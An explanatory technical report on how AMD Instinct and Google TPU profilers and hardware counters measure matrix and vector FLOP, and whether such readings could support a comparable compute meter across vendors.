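# Performance counters and profilers on non-Nvidia AI accelerators, and whether their readings can be compared

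## What accelerators measure about themselves, and what a compute meter would need

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the massively parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. AMD sells the Instinct series, Intel sells Gaudi and Huawei sells Ascend. Several smaller Chinese firms also make their own accelerators.

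The makers also supply software that shows what a chip is doing. A profiler records in detail what one program does on the chip, including which parts of it ran, when each began and ended, and how many instructions of some type the chip carried out. Programmers usually run one for a short period, for example to find out why a training run is slow. Telemetry is a coarser stream of readings, such as utilization, power draw and temperature, that a data centre can collect continuously, for example to find an overheating server. Nvidia's tools are familiar examples of both. Nsight Compute is a profiler that reads counters in the hardware, and the nvidia-smi command prints telemetry.

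People have begun to ask whether someone other than the chip's user could also use such readings to learn how much computation the chip has done. A compute meter is a device or procedure for doing this. To be very useful, it would need a unit that means the same thing on every vendor's chip, and whether such a unit exists depends on what the chips count.

### One matrix multiplication on two designs

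*How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as basically a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. A similar description would fit most accelerators, because most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

Take a matrix A with M rows and K columns, and a matrix B with K rows and N columns. Their product has M × N entries, and each entry is a sum of K products. If A is 2 × 3 and B is 3 × 2, there are four entries with three multiplications each, so twelve multiplications. The hardware does each multiplication together with an addition, as a single step a × b + c, the fused multiply-add. In NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* each fused multiply-add counts as two operations, which gives the standard formula:

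FLOP = 2 × M × N × K

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The standard formula gives 24 FLOP for the small example. Counting by hand gives 20, because adding three products takes two additions and the formula counts three. The chip does perform the third addition, because it adds each product to a running total that starts at zero. The hand count is a sixth lower when K = 3, but only about 0.01% lower when K = 4,096, which is small enough to ignore. For multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the formula gives about 137 billion FLOP.

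A GPU splits the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads. One instruction goes to a few dozen threads at once, a style of execution called SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). The group copies strips of A and B into fast on-chip memory, then steps along the K dimension, adding to its running totals. On current GPUs, the threads jointly issue a matrix instruction, and a dedicated matrix unit multiplies two small blocks. If each block is 16 × 16, one instruction performs 8,192 FLOP, and the 4,096-wide multiplication takes 16,777,216 instructions. When the block size is known, multiplying a register's count of matrix instructions by the FLOP per instruction gives the total number of operations.

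TPUs and Trainium instead use a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add cells through which numbers flow in step. Google's Cloud TPU v2 has a grid of 128 × 128 cells that multiplies in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and accumulates in 32 bits, according to slides from the Hot Chips conference (2019). In a common arrangement, each cell first loads one number from B and keeps it. Rows of A then enter from the side. On every clock tick, each cell multiplies the number passing through by its own, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the result down. Finished sums leave at the bottom edge. *TPU Deep Dive* explains that such a grid needs no further control logic once the data are in and, if it is large enough, no memory traffic between input and output.

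All 16,384 cells together do 32,768 FLOP per tick. The 137 billion FLOP keep the grid busy for about 4.2 million ticks, or some six milliseconds at the 22.5 trillion FLOP/s that the slides give for one core. There is no separate instruction for each multiplication, so the natural things to count are busy ticks or blocks of data. If B is only 100 × 100, the useful numbers fill 10,000 cells and the others sit idle or do empty work, so multiplying busy ticks by 32,768 overstates the useful arithmetic by 64%. Counting matrix instructions on a GPU has the same weakness wherever a tile extends past the edge of the matrix, though the blocks are smaller and usually less work is wasted.

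### Peak rate, MFU and HFU

The peak rate of a matrix unit is what it could do if every cell worked on every tick:

peak rate = 2 × number of multiply-add cells × clock frequency

A rate of 22.5 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v2 core implies a clock of just under 700 million ticks per second. A chip normally has several peak rates, because narrower number formats run faster. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles throughput.

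Dividing work done by peak rate gives a utilization, and two versions are in common use. For n chips of peak rate P running for t seconds:

MFU (model FLOPs utilization) = operations the model needs in theory / (n × P × t)

HFU (hardware FLOPs utilization) = operations the chips carried out / (n × P × t)

The difference comes mostly from recomputation. Training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (a number the model learns) per token (a word or piece of a word). The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes 2 of these, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes 4. To save memory, programmers often discard the forward pass's intermediate results and recompute them later, which adds up to 2 more. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, a training step covers one million tokens, and 100 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, together finish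 the step in 1.5 seconds. The step requires 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the chips carry out 8 × 10¹⁶ with full recomputation, and at peak they could have done 15 × 10¹⁶, so MFU is 40% and HFU is 53%. Dividing by an 8-bit peak twice as high gives 20% and 27% for the same run, and all four figures are correct.

MFU is the better guide for a team that wants its model finished quickly, because it doesn't count recomputation. However, no register on the chip can supply it, because its numerator is the number of operations the model requires, which has to be calculated from the model itself. At best, the hardware can count the operations it executes, which is the numerator of HFU.

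### Where a reading comes from

A hardware performance counter is a register on the chip that increases by one, or by a fixed amount, each time a given event occurs. In principle, its count of that event is exact. But a chip has far more countable events than registers to count them, so a profiler that needs many events may rotate the registers among them and scale up the results, which makes its output an estimate. The counted event may also be only a proxy for what one wants to measure, as with the busy ticks above.

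A trace lists timed events, showing when each operation started and stopped. The durations are exact to within the resolution of the clock, but the trace doesn't record how much arithmetic was done. For a matrix multiplication that lasted 200 microseconds, one has to find the shapes of the matrices elsewhere to calculate that it took 137 billion FLOP, at a rate of 687 trillion per second. Traces also fill memory quickly, so people record seconds of activity rather than weeks.

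Periodic sampling means checking the chip's state at intervals and assuming that it was similar in between, so the result is a statistical estimate. If a tool checks 100 times and finds the chip busy in half of the checks, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, assuming the checks are independent. A training program that repeats the same step can easily break that assumption if the checks keep landing on the same part of the step. People also use the word "sampling" for reading a cumulative counter at intervals, but that method misses no events between readings unless the register overflows or somebody resets it. If the register stood at 5 billion at noon and at 9 billion an hour later, 4 billion events took place in that hour.

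Some readings are percentages calculated by firmware, the software built into the chip or its board. Such a percentage may come from an excellent counter or from crude sampling, and users cannot tell which from the number alone. Without the maker's definition of the numerator, the denominator and the time window, they cannot convert it into operations, so they cannot call it exact.

A static cost estimate does not involve the chip at all. A compiler or a framework (the library in which programmers write models) adds up operations from the shapes in the program, as the formula 2 × M × N × K does for one multiplication. People do the same for whole models. Epoch AI uses this count for each token that a language model processes:

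FLOP per token = 2 × N + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

N is the number of parameters active for that token. The other term covers attention, the step in which the model compares the token with the text before it. d_k and d_v are the lengths of the lists of numbers that this step compares and combines, and "heads" are copies of the step that run in parallel in each layer. For a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, 60 layers, 64 heads, and d_k and d_v both equal to 128, the parameters account for 100 billion FLOP per token. At a context of 100,000 tokens, attention adds 197 billion, so an estimate that left it out would miss two thirds of the work. A careful static estimate is exact for the program as written, but it can't establish whether the program ran, how many times it ran, or what the compiler changed. Compilers' own estimates are also wrong in some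 well-known cases.

### From tuning tool to meter

The makers built these tools to help people speed up their programs. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* is for readers who want to understand how efficiently a neural network uses a given GPU. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* groups profiling with debugging, as steps to take when code has problems. A recording of a few typical seconds is enough for this, and it does little harm if the profiler slows the program down or a metric's definition changes in the next release. Most importantly, the person reading the number wants it to be right.

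A compute meter has to be cumulative, so that subtracting the reading on 1 February from the reading on 1 March gives February's computation, whatever happened in between. An average percentage is a poor substitute because the total it implies depends on how the percentage is defined. If a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s shows 40% for thirty days, and the percentage means operations divided by peak, the chip has done about 10²¹ FLOP. If the percentage means the share of time in which any program was running, the total could be anywhere from almost nothing up to that figure. The meter's register also has to be wide enough. At peak, the same chip would issue about 122 billion of the 8,192-FLOP instructions each second, so a single 32-bit register counting them for the whole chip would overflow after 35 milliseconds, and a 64-bit one after nearly five years.

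The meter also has to be always on, since a user with something to hide would not start a profiler. Its unit has to keep the same meaning across new drivers, chips and number formats. And an outsider needs grounds to trust the reading, even though the user, or the cloud company that runs the machine, controls the software it passes through. It helps to run a known workload, such as the 4,096-wide multiplication, and check whether the total rises by 137 billion. This tests the meter's accuracy at the time but does little against later tampering.

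Regulators have the most obvious use for a compute meter, because several governments attach requirements to models trained above a given amount of compute, as Epoch AI notes. Researchers would like one too. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI has to estimate from outside how much computing power each leading developer uses. This differs from how much the developer owns, because some developers rent.

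A meter that worked only on Nvidia's chips would miss more than a third of the new capacity. Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power that the major chip designers shipped between April and June 2026, Google for 25.4%, Amazon for 4.6%, AMD for 4.1% and Huawei for 3.2%, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting*. Google's shipments seem to be growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute in Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from that quarter to the next, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

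These shares are rough. *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI draws on earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. The database covers five designers, so the total excludes Intel's Gaudi and the smaller Chinese makers. The shares also depend on the unit. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. It calls the result an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

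Epoch AI's second yardstick estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when running AI agents, taking into account memory and the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives the Blackwell family's share of all capacity sold by mid-2026 as about 73% by this measure, compared with 50% by peak arithmetic. The remaining 27% or so includes older Nvidia chips as well as every other maker's. Neither yardstick measures what the chips actually did. When Epoch AI checked its estimates against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the Nvidia GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

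### Five questions for every chip

The chips in the following sections differ a great deal, and so do their tools. Five questions make the readings comparable.

1. What does the tool count? It may be multiplications, instructions, busy ticks, or just time during which some program was present. Only the first two lead to FLOP without further assumptions about how full the matrix unit was, and instructions do so only if one knows the size of each.

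2. Has the maker documented it? A name such as "tensor utilization" is not a definition. One needs the numerator, the denominator, and the chips and software versions to which they apply.

3. Does the number come from counting, sampling or estimating? The same tool can mix all three on one screen.

4. Can it run all the time? This depends on how much it slows the program, whether two tools can use the counters at once, and whether the total survives a restart.

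5. Who controls the reading? It may be the programmer, the owner of the machine or the maker of the chip, and sometimes these are the same company. Google holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that consists of its own TPUs, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Nearly a fifth of the total, then, sits in chips whose designer is also their owner.

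## AMD Instinct: published hardware counters and the ROCm profiling tools

AMD publishes a list of more than 200 hardware counters for its Instinct GPUs. A few of them count matrix operations directly, and a single multiplication converts their readings to FLOP. However, the documentation has gaps for the newer number formats, and AMD says it has not finished validating the counters.

An Instinct GPU has many compute units, each containing vector units and matrix units. The vector units apply one instruction to a group of 64 threads, which AMD calls a wavefront. The matrix units run instructions that AMD calls MFMA (matrix fused multiply-add). The MI200, MI300 and MI350 series are successive generations of this design, and each added number formats and counters.

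### Counting one kernel or the whole device

ROCm is AMD's software for running programs on its GPUs. The lowest layer of its profiling tools is ROCprofiler-SDK, a library that other software uses to set up and read the counters. The rocprofv3 command uses this library to record counters or traces while a program runs. ROCm Compute Profiler, formerly Omniperf, collects many counters and reports them as rates, percentages and comparisons with the chip's peak. PAPI, a library that supports several makers' chips, can also read the counters.

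All of these are tuning tools. In slides for a 2025 tutorial, AMD organises them around questions such as "How well am I using the GPU?" and "Why am I seeing this performance?"

ROCprofiler-SDK has two counting modes. Dispatch counting returns a separate record for each kernel, a piece of work (such as one matrix multiplication) that the host computer sends to the GPU. These records add up to the program's total if the tool recorded every kernel. Device counting, which is better suited to metering, reads the counters for the whole GPU over a period, regardless of which kernels run.

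In both modes, according to AMD's *ROCprofiler-SDK counter collection services*, the software must first supply a profile, which is a list of counters to collect on one particular GPU. A profile for one GPU doesn't work on another. An auditor therefore can't get a past total from an Instinct chip unless someone had set it up to collect that count at the time.

The library also has an experimental feature called kernel replay, which rocprofv3 offers through a "beta" option. It runs the same kernel several times, so a tool can collect some counters on the first run and others on later runs. This gets around the shortage of registers without any scaling up, but the report combines different executions, so the numbers won't fit together exactly if the kernel behaves differently from run to run. Replay is also useless for metering real work, because the chip has to repeat the work each time.

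### From a counter to FLOP

The most useful counter for a model that trains in bfloat16 has the unwieldy name SQ_INSTS_VALU_MFMA_MOPS_BF16. "SQ" is the sequencer, the part of the chip that issues instructions, and "MOPS" stands for matrix operations. In AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics*, the definition is the number of BF16 matrix operations "in the unit of 512". The same list has counters of this type for 8-bit integers and for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit floating point. For all the floating-point ones:

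matrix FLOP = 512 × reading

This assumes that a multiply-add counts as two operations. AMD gives the counter's unit as FLOP, which suggests that it does. AMD's *MI350 Series performance counters* is more explicit about a newer counter of the same family. It defines the reading as the number of math operations performed, "(add or mul)", divided by 512. A multiply-add contains one of each, so it would count as two operations under this definition.

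The 4,096-wide multiplication takes 137,438,953,472 FLOP, so the BF16 counter should rise by 268,435,456. Counting instructions gives the same total. With 16 × 16 blocks, the multiplication takes 16,777,216 matrix instructions, each of which should raise the counter by 16. If the matrices don't divide evenly into blocks, the reading will be higher because the hardware pads them.

An operation count can also be used without knowing the size of each instruction. For example, *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026) describes 8-bit instructions on 16 × 16 × 32 tiles for the MI300A, a version of the chip that includes CPU cores. Each does 16,384 FLOP, twice as much as an instruction on 16 × 16 × 16 tiles. If a program mixed the two sizes, its instruction count wouldn't measure how much arithmetic it did, but its operation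 count would still be right.

AMD classifies matrix instructions by their input format, so an instruction that multiplies bfloat16 numbers and accumulates the sums in 32 bits, as is normal in training, belongs in the BF16 counter.

The MI300X is harder to read because its compute units are spread over eight dies, each with its own counters. The chip's total is the sum of the eight readings. If the 4,096-wide multiplication divides evenly, each die should contribute 33,554,432, so someone who mistook one die's reading for the whole chip's would miss seven eighths of the work. ROCprofiler-SDK attaches an instance ID to every record, which software can use to tell the copies of a counter apart before combining them.

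Operation counts can correctly be summed across dies, but some other counters can't. GRBM_COUNT counts clock cycles whether or not the GPU is doing anything, so adding the counts from eight dies over the same second would give eight seconds' worth of cycles. Even within one die, the right way to combine readings from copies of a unit depends on what one wants to know. For the units that calculate memory addresses, AMD lists the sum, average, minimum and maximum of busy cycles. The MI350 list also includes CPC_LTE_ALL, a counter that only the "master" die manages.

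### Vector arithmetic, with errors in both directions

The vector units handle the arithmetic that isn't matrix multiplication. For most of it, the chip counts instructions, and ROCm Compute Profiler converts them into FLOP. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* gives the rules: an addition or a multiplication is one operation, a function such as a square root is also one, and a fused multiply-add is two. Because one instruction applies to a wavefront of 64 threads, the conversion for each number format is:

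vector FLOP = 64 × (ADD + MUL + TRANS + 2 × FMA)

ADD, MUL, TRANS and FMA count the instructions of each kind, and TRANS includes square roots and similar functions. One multiply-add (FMA) instruction counts as 128 FLOP.

The formula overstates the work when some threads are switched off. An "if" in a program can send threads in the same wavefront down different branches. The GPU handles this with an execution mask, which has one bit for each of the wavefront's 64 threads. According to AMD's description of the chips, threads that the mask has switched off don't execute the instruction, but the profiler counts all 64 threads regardless. If 16 threads are active during a multiply-add, they do 32 FLOP and the tool reports 128. It also reports 128 when no thread is active.

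Packed instructions cause the opposite error, an undercount. The instruction v_pk_add_f32 adds two pairs of numbers in each thread, so a full wavefront does 128 additions. AMD's convention counts the instruction as an ordinary addition, so the tool reports 64. If only half of the threads are active during a packed addition, the two errors cancel out, and the true and reported counts are both 64.

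A user can partly correct for the mask by multiplying the FLOP by "VALU Active Threads" divided by 64. The profiler reports this metric as the average number of threads active during vector instructions. But the average covers all vector instructions, including the integer arithmetic that computes memory addresses, and the floating-point instructions may have had a different share of active threads.

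The MI350 series has new counters that count 16-, 32- and 64-bit vector FLOP directly, rather than instructions, and exclude matrix work. This could fix the problem with packed instructions. AMD doesn't specify whether these counters take the mask into account, but the MI350's new bandwidth counters for on-chip memory do, since their definitions multiply the size of each instruction by the number of active threads.

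These errors hardly matter for large neural networks. If a program does the 4,096-wide multiplication and then adds a number to each of the 16.8 million entries of the result, the additions make up about 0.01% of the total operations, so even miscounting them by a factor of four would have a negligible effect. The errors would matter for a program that did all its multiplications on the vector units. Such a program would run much more slowly, and the older counting rules would give half the true number of packed multiply-adds.

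### Two percentages for the same kernel

ROCm Compute Profiler gives at least two figures that someone might call "matrix utilization". One is MFMA Utilization:

MFMA Utilization = cycles in which the matrix unit was busy / total compute-unit cycles

The other is the rate of matrix FLOP as a percentage of the theoretical peak for one number format. AMD calculates some of these peaks from the chip's maximum clock frequency, and its *System Speed-of-Light* warns that this may not be realistic for all workloads. Suppose a chip has a maximum clock of 2,000 MHz but slows to 1,500 MHz under heavy load, and its matrix units are busy on every cycle. Then MFMA Utilization is 100%, but the chip reaches at most 75% of a peak calculated this way.

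Number format is another reason MFMA Utilization can differ from the percentages of peak. On the MI300A, 8-bit matrix instructions have twice the theoretical throughput of 16-bit ones, so a matrix unit that is always busy can do twice as many FLOP in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but MFMA Utilization is 100% in both cases. Each format has its own percentage of peak. A kernel that spends half its time at the full 16-bit rate and half at the full 8-bit rate therefore gets 50% for each format, while its MFMA Utilization is 100%.

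AMD's definition of MFMA Utilization is also ambiguous. "Total compute-unit cycles" could mean the cycles of all compute units while the kernel ran, or only those of the units that had work. If a kernel uses half of the units and keeps their matrix hardware fully busy, the result is 50% on the first reading and 100% on the second. The first reading is more likely, because AMD also describes the metric as a percentage of the kernel's duration, and it writes "total active CU cycles" when it means to exclude idle units, as in its definition of instructions per cycle.

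The raw counters used to calculate the percentage have different units. The counter for busy matrix cycles is in cycles, whereas the one for busy compute units is in "quad-cycles", or blocks of four cycles. Dividing the first by the second without converting makes the result four times too high.

Dividing the busy matrix cycles by the number of matrix instructions gives the average duration of a matrix instruction, which can be used to check the counters. AMD suggests comparing this average with the expected duration listed in its Matrix Instruction Calculator. If the two disagree for a kernel that uses only one type of matrix instruction, at least one of the counters is wrong.

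AMD warns that scheduling overhead affects the measured duration of a kernel, especially below one millisecond. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 4,096-wide multiplication takes only about 0.14 milliseconds, so it works well for testing the operation count but poorly for testing any rate or percentage of peak. Multiplying 16,384-wide matrices would be better for testing rates and percentages because it takes 64 times as long, nearly nine milliseconds.

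### Validation still "in progress"

On 16 January 2024, AMD's *MI200 performance counters and metrics* (2024) carried a note that preliminary validation of all MI200 counters was "in progress". Asterisks marked at least 19 counters that required further evaluation, including those that count skipped vector instructions and memory violations. None of the matrix operation counters had an asterisk.

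The note was still there two years later, in a copy of AMD's *MI300 and MI200 series performance counters and metrics* dated 16 February 2026 and hosted by Debian, a version of Linux. The same sentence covers both series, and it also appears on AMD's current page. The note still explains what an asterisk means, but none of the raw counters has one any more. AMD may have finished evaluating the doubtful counters, or it may have lost the asterisks when it reformatted the page. The MI350 list has no validation note, which could equally mean that validation is complete or that nobody wrote a note.

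These lists don't give an error margin, which a regulator would want. That doesn't mean the counters are inaccurate, and the statement "Preliminary validation is in progress" may well be out of date.

A counter's definition can also differ between the 2024 list and the current one, or between chips, even when its name stays the same. The counter for the cycles that active threads spend on vector operations was given in cycles in 2024 and is now given in quad-cycles, so one of the two lists is wrong by a factor of four. Another counter, for instructions that use the compute unit's local memory, includes a class of general memory instructions on the MI200 but not on the MI300. Software that matched this counter by name across the two chips would therefore compare counts of different sets of instructions.

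The matrix operation counters have been more stable. Their names, their unit of 512 and their definitions are the same in both lists, apart from small changes in how the definitions are worded. This is encouraging for a compute meter, which would need these counters most.

### Missing entries for 8-bit and sparse arithmetic

The MI300 introduced matrix arithmetic in 8-bit floating point. AMD (2024) describes two versions, one with a 4-bit exponent and 3-bit mantissa and the other with a 5-bit exponent and 2-bit mantissa. ROCm Compute Profiler reports 8-bit floating-point operations for the MI300 series and later, but neither the MI300 nor the MI350 counter list includes a counter for them.

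The counter probably exists and AMD left it out of the list, because the profiler could hardly work out the number without it. The profiler could subtract the 16-bit, 32-bit and other instructions from the total number of matrix instructions to get the 8-bit ones, but that would count instructions rather than FLOP, and instructions differ in how many operations they perform.

AMD has also clearly omitted an existing counter from its lists before. In January 2024, it listed a counter for bfloat16 matrix instructions on the MI200. The current list also covers the MI200 but lacks that counter, although the profiler still reports bfloat16 matrix instructions for that chip. The MI350 list is even less complete. It has no operation counters for bfloat16 or ordinary 16-bit numbers, though the profiler reports operations in both formats. The list seems to contain mainly what is new or different on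 the MI350. If so, its lack of an 8-bit counter would suggest that the MI300 already had one.

The profiler's documentation also contains mistakes. *System Speed-of-Light* describes the 8-bit metric as counting "8-bit brain floating point" operations, but brain floating point is another name for bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Somebody evidently copied the text from the neighbouring entry. This doesn't affect the number, but it suggests that nobody has checked these definitions as carefully as a legal standard would require.

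The documentation is better for the MI350's 6-bit and 4-bit formats, listing both an instruction counter and an operation counter, again in units of 512. The two formats share these counters, so a reading doesn't show how much of the work was in 4 bits. That would be a problem for any meter that weighted operations by precision.

Sparse arithmetic is the largest gap. The MI300 and MI350 support 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Special matrix instructions skip the zeros and can double the speed. AMD (2025) advertises sparse matrix support in a brochure for the MI350 series. Neither list has a counter with "sparse" or SMFMA, AMD's abbreviation for these instructions, in its name. SMFMA appears only in the definitions of the MI350's vector counters, which say that the counters exclude these instructions.

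So it isn't clear how much a sparse version of the 4,096-wide multiplication would add to the BF16 counter. It would add 268,435,456 if the hardware counts the skipped multiplications, and half that if it counts only the ones it performs. It would add nothing if the counter ignores sparse instructions, in which case a user could hide a lot of computation by using them.

A similar but smaller uncertainty applies to 8-bit integers. On the vector units, AMD counts any integer instruction as one operation per thread, even a multiply-add. If the matrix counter followed the same rule, its reading for an integer matrix multiplication would be half that for a floating-point one of the same shape.

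| Format of the inputs | Operation counter in AMD's lists | Expected reading for the 4,096-wide multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (both types), 32-bit and 64-bit floating point | One for each | 268,435,456 |
| 8-bit integer | Yes | 268,435,456, or half if a multiply-add counts as one |
| 8-bit floating point | None, although the profiler reports the FLOP | 268,435,456 if it works like the others |
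| 6-bit and 4-bit floating point (MI350) | One for both | 268,435,456 |
| 2:4 sparse | None | 268,435,456, 134,217,728 or 0 |

Anyone with access to the chips could settle most of these questions in an afternoon by running the multiplication once in each format and reading all the counters, including the one that counts matrix instructions of every type. If that counter rises by millions while all the operation counters stay at zero, the chip is doing work that the operation counters don't cover.

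### Readings that can run all the time

AMD's tools for continuous monitoring, which can run for months, are separate from its profilers. AMD SMI, a command-line tool and library, provides telemetry, much as nvidia-smi does for Nvidia's chips. The AMD device metrics exporter sends GPU readings to the data centre's monitoring software.

A meter would need the operation counters running permanently, not just a coarse utilization figure. AMD's counter list, for example, defines GPUBusy as the "percentage of time GPU is busy", and a kernel that only copied data could keep it at 100%.

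Device counting looks like the natural way to keep a running total of matrix operations. A small program could set up the matrix operation counters on each GPU, read them every few seconds, and add up the increases. On an MI350 it would need five counters from the older list, one for 6-bit and 4-bit numbers, and presumably one for 8-bit floating point. All of these belong to the sequencer, so they compete for the same registers. If they don't all fit, the program has to rotate them, and the total becomes an estimate instead of a count. That estimate will be poor whenever a workload switches formats at the wrong point in the rotation.

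If a meter holds registers permanently, programmers cannot use them to profile their code, so they would constantly ask the meter's operator to switch it off. The machine's administrator could also end the program, set up a profile without the 8-bit counter, or edit the total afterwards.

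## Google TPU: compiler-reported FLOPs and the hardware counters opened in 2026

Google's profiler for TPUs, XProf, takes most of its FLOP figures from the compiler and measures only how long each operation ran, whereas AMD's profiler takes its figures from counters on the chip. TPUs also have hardware counters, and in 2026 Google released tools that let outside users read thousands of them. The documentation explains how to calculate a utilization percentage for a few of these counters, but not how to convert that percentage to FLOPs. Running a multiplication with a known FLOP count could probably establish the conversion.

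### How XProf builds a profile

Programmers write models for TPUs in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch. The XLA compiler translates the model into a graph of high-level operations (HLO), such as matrix multiplications and sums, and then into instructions for the chip. The profiler XProf is part of OpenXLA, the open-source project around this compiler. *Supercharge ML performance on xPUs with the new XProf profiler* (Anantharaman, 2025) announced a new version for outside developers. XProf also works with GPUs and, through a plug-in interface, with other makers' chips.

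According to Google Cloud's *XProf* (2026), the slides of a conference talk from May, a profile combines the compiler's records about the program, timed events from the hardware, performance counter readings, and markers that programmers place in their own code.

While compiling the program, XLA determines each operation's shape and estimates its cost. When the program runs, the chip produces a stream of timed events. XProf matches each event to its operation using the program counter, which gives the position in the compiled instructions. On large systems, the TPUs synchronize their clocks so that events from thousands of chips fit on one timeline. The resulting profile might show that one multiplication ran 400 times and took 80 milliseconds in total.

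The user has to start the recording. In JAX, a programmer can put one command before the code of interest and another after it, or start a small server inside the program and request a recording of a set number of milliseconds from outside. Recordings often cover only a few training steps. Google Cloud's *Profile your model on Cloud TPU VMs* gives an example that records steps 1 to 3 and then steps 8 to 10.

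### FLOP from the compiler, time from the chip

One of XProf's tables has a row for every high-level operation that ran. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* gives the rule for its FLOP rates:

FLOP rate = compiler's estimate of the operation's FLOP / measured time

For the 4,096-wide multiplication, the compiler should report 137 billion FLOP, which can be divided by the time from the trace to get a rate. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Profile Tool* describes another view, which divides such rates by the chip's peak to get utilization.

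If the compiler's FLOP estimate is half the true count, the calculated FLOP rate and utilization will also be half their true values, and the timing data won't show the error. XLA miscounts FLOPs for some kinds of program.

The figures are still better than a purely static estimate, because the trace records how many times the operation ran. Multiplying the measured 400 occurrences by the estimated 137 billion FLOP per occurrence gives about 55 trillion FLOP for the recorded period.

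The estimates are least reliable for custom kernels. Programmers seeking more speed can bypass much of XLA by writing a kernel in a lower-level language such as Pallas. XLA then inserts the kernel into the program as a "custom call". Google's *Unlocking TPU performance*, a blog post of 8 June 2026, warns that metrics based on XLA's cost model can be highly skewed for such kernels, or not work at all. If a model did 60% of its arithmetic in custom kernels and the cost model counted none of it, the table would show only 40% of the FLOP.

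The same table can help in calculating MFU, because XProf uses information from the compiler to mark operations that recompute earlier results. In the earlier example of a training step, the chips carried out 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, of which 2 × 10¹⁶ were recomputation. If the compiler flagged all of the recomputation, subtracting the flagged rows would leave the 6 × 10¹⁶ that the model needs. The "Model GFLOPS/s" column includes recomputation, because it divides the compiler's FLOP for each operation, recomputed or not, by the measured time.

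### Normalizing to bf16

XProf has another column for "normalized" FLOP rates, which adjusts for the number format of each operation. OpenXLA's example is the TPU v6e, whose peak rate for 8-bit integers is twice its peak for bfloat16, or bf16. XProf converts everything to bf16 by default. OpenXLA describes the conversion in words, and they imply this formula:

normalized FLOP = FLOP × (bf16 peak / peak for the operation's own format)

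On a v6e, an 8-bit version of the 4,096-wide multiplication would therefore count as about 69 billion normalized FLOP instead of 137 billion.

This makes sense if the aim is to see how well a program uses the chip. In the earlier example, a kernel spends half its time at the full 16-bit rate and half at the full 8-bit rate, and AMD's profiler reports 50% for each format. With XProf's normalization, the two halves add up to 100% of the bf16 peak, which fairly describes a chip that is never idle. Without normalization, they would add up to 150%.

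Normalized FLOP would be a strange unit for a compute meter, however, because the conversion depends on the chip. On a TPU that ran 8-bit integers no faster than bf16, the same 8-bit multiplication would count as 137 billion, so a developer who used both chips would get different totals for the same work. On a v6e, moving a program from bf16 to 8-bit integers would halve its normalized total without changing the number of multiplications. Whether a meter should give less weight to 8-bit arithmetic is a policy question, but the weight shouldn't vary by accident from chip to chip.

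### Two figures from counters

Two of XProf's standard views do use hardware counters. The first is the overview page, which shows a utilization percentage for the matrix unit (MXU). According to OpenXLA's *Overview Page*, this percentage is based on hardware counters and appears only for training runs, which XProf identifies by looking for backward-pass operations. OpenXLA warns that some data in this view may be incorrect for inference (running a finished model). *Overview Page* gives no formula for the percentage.

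The second is the roofline chart, which compares a program's speed with two limits of the chip:

highest possible FLOP/s = the smaller of (FLOP per byte × memory bandwidth) and (peak FLOP/s)

Suppose a program does 100 FLOP for every byte it fetches from memory, and the memory delivers 3 trillion bytes per second. The program can't exceed 300 trillion FLOP/s, even if the matrix unit has a peak of 1,000 trillion.

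XProf normally uses XLA's cost model to place a program on this chart. But OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* lists one additional point, for the whole recording, with a FLOP rate that comes from hardware counters. Individual operations have no such point, and OpenXLA doesn't explain how XProf converts the counters to FLOP.

Even so, the two points are useful together because they cover the same period. If the compiler-based point is at 200 trillion FLOP/s and the counter-based one is at 400 trillion, the cost model may have missed half of the arithmetic, perhaps because it ran in custom kernels. Alternatively, half of the matrix unit's operations may have been on padding, which the compiler didn't count. Someone who knows the program could usually tell which explanation is right, but an auditor couldn't tell from the two numbers alone.

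### The Utilization Viewer's formulas

A newer tool, the Utilization Viewer, converts raw counters into a percentage for each part of the chip. For this one, the formulas are public. OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer* gives the following for the matrix unit:

MXU utilization = matmul instructions / (cycles / 8)

The numerator of the utilization formula is the counter count_matmul. The denominator is the number of cycles divided by eight, because the matrix unit accepts one instruction every eight cycles. Suppose a recording covers 800,000 cycles and count_matmul rises by 50,000. The unit could have accepted 100,000 instructions in that time, so its utilization is 50%.

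The unit that transposes matrices and the unit that sums and rearranges numbers also accept one instruction every eight cycles. The scalar unit and the vector arithmetic units accept two instructions per cycle, so the tool divides their instructions by twice the number of cycles. For them, 50,000 instructions in 800,000 cycles would be only about 3% utilization. For data transfers, the tool reports the bytes moved per cycle as a share of the available bandwidth.

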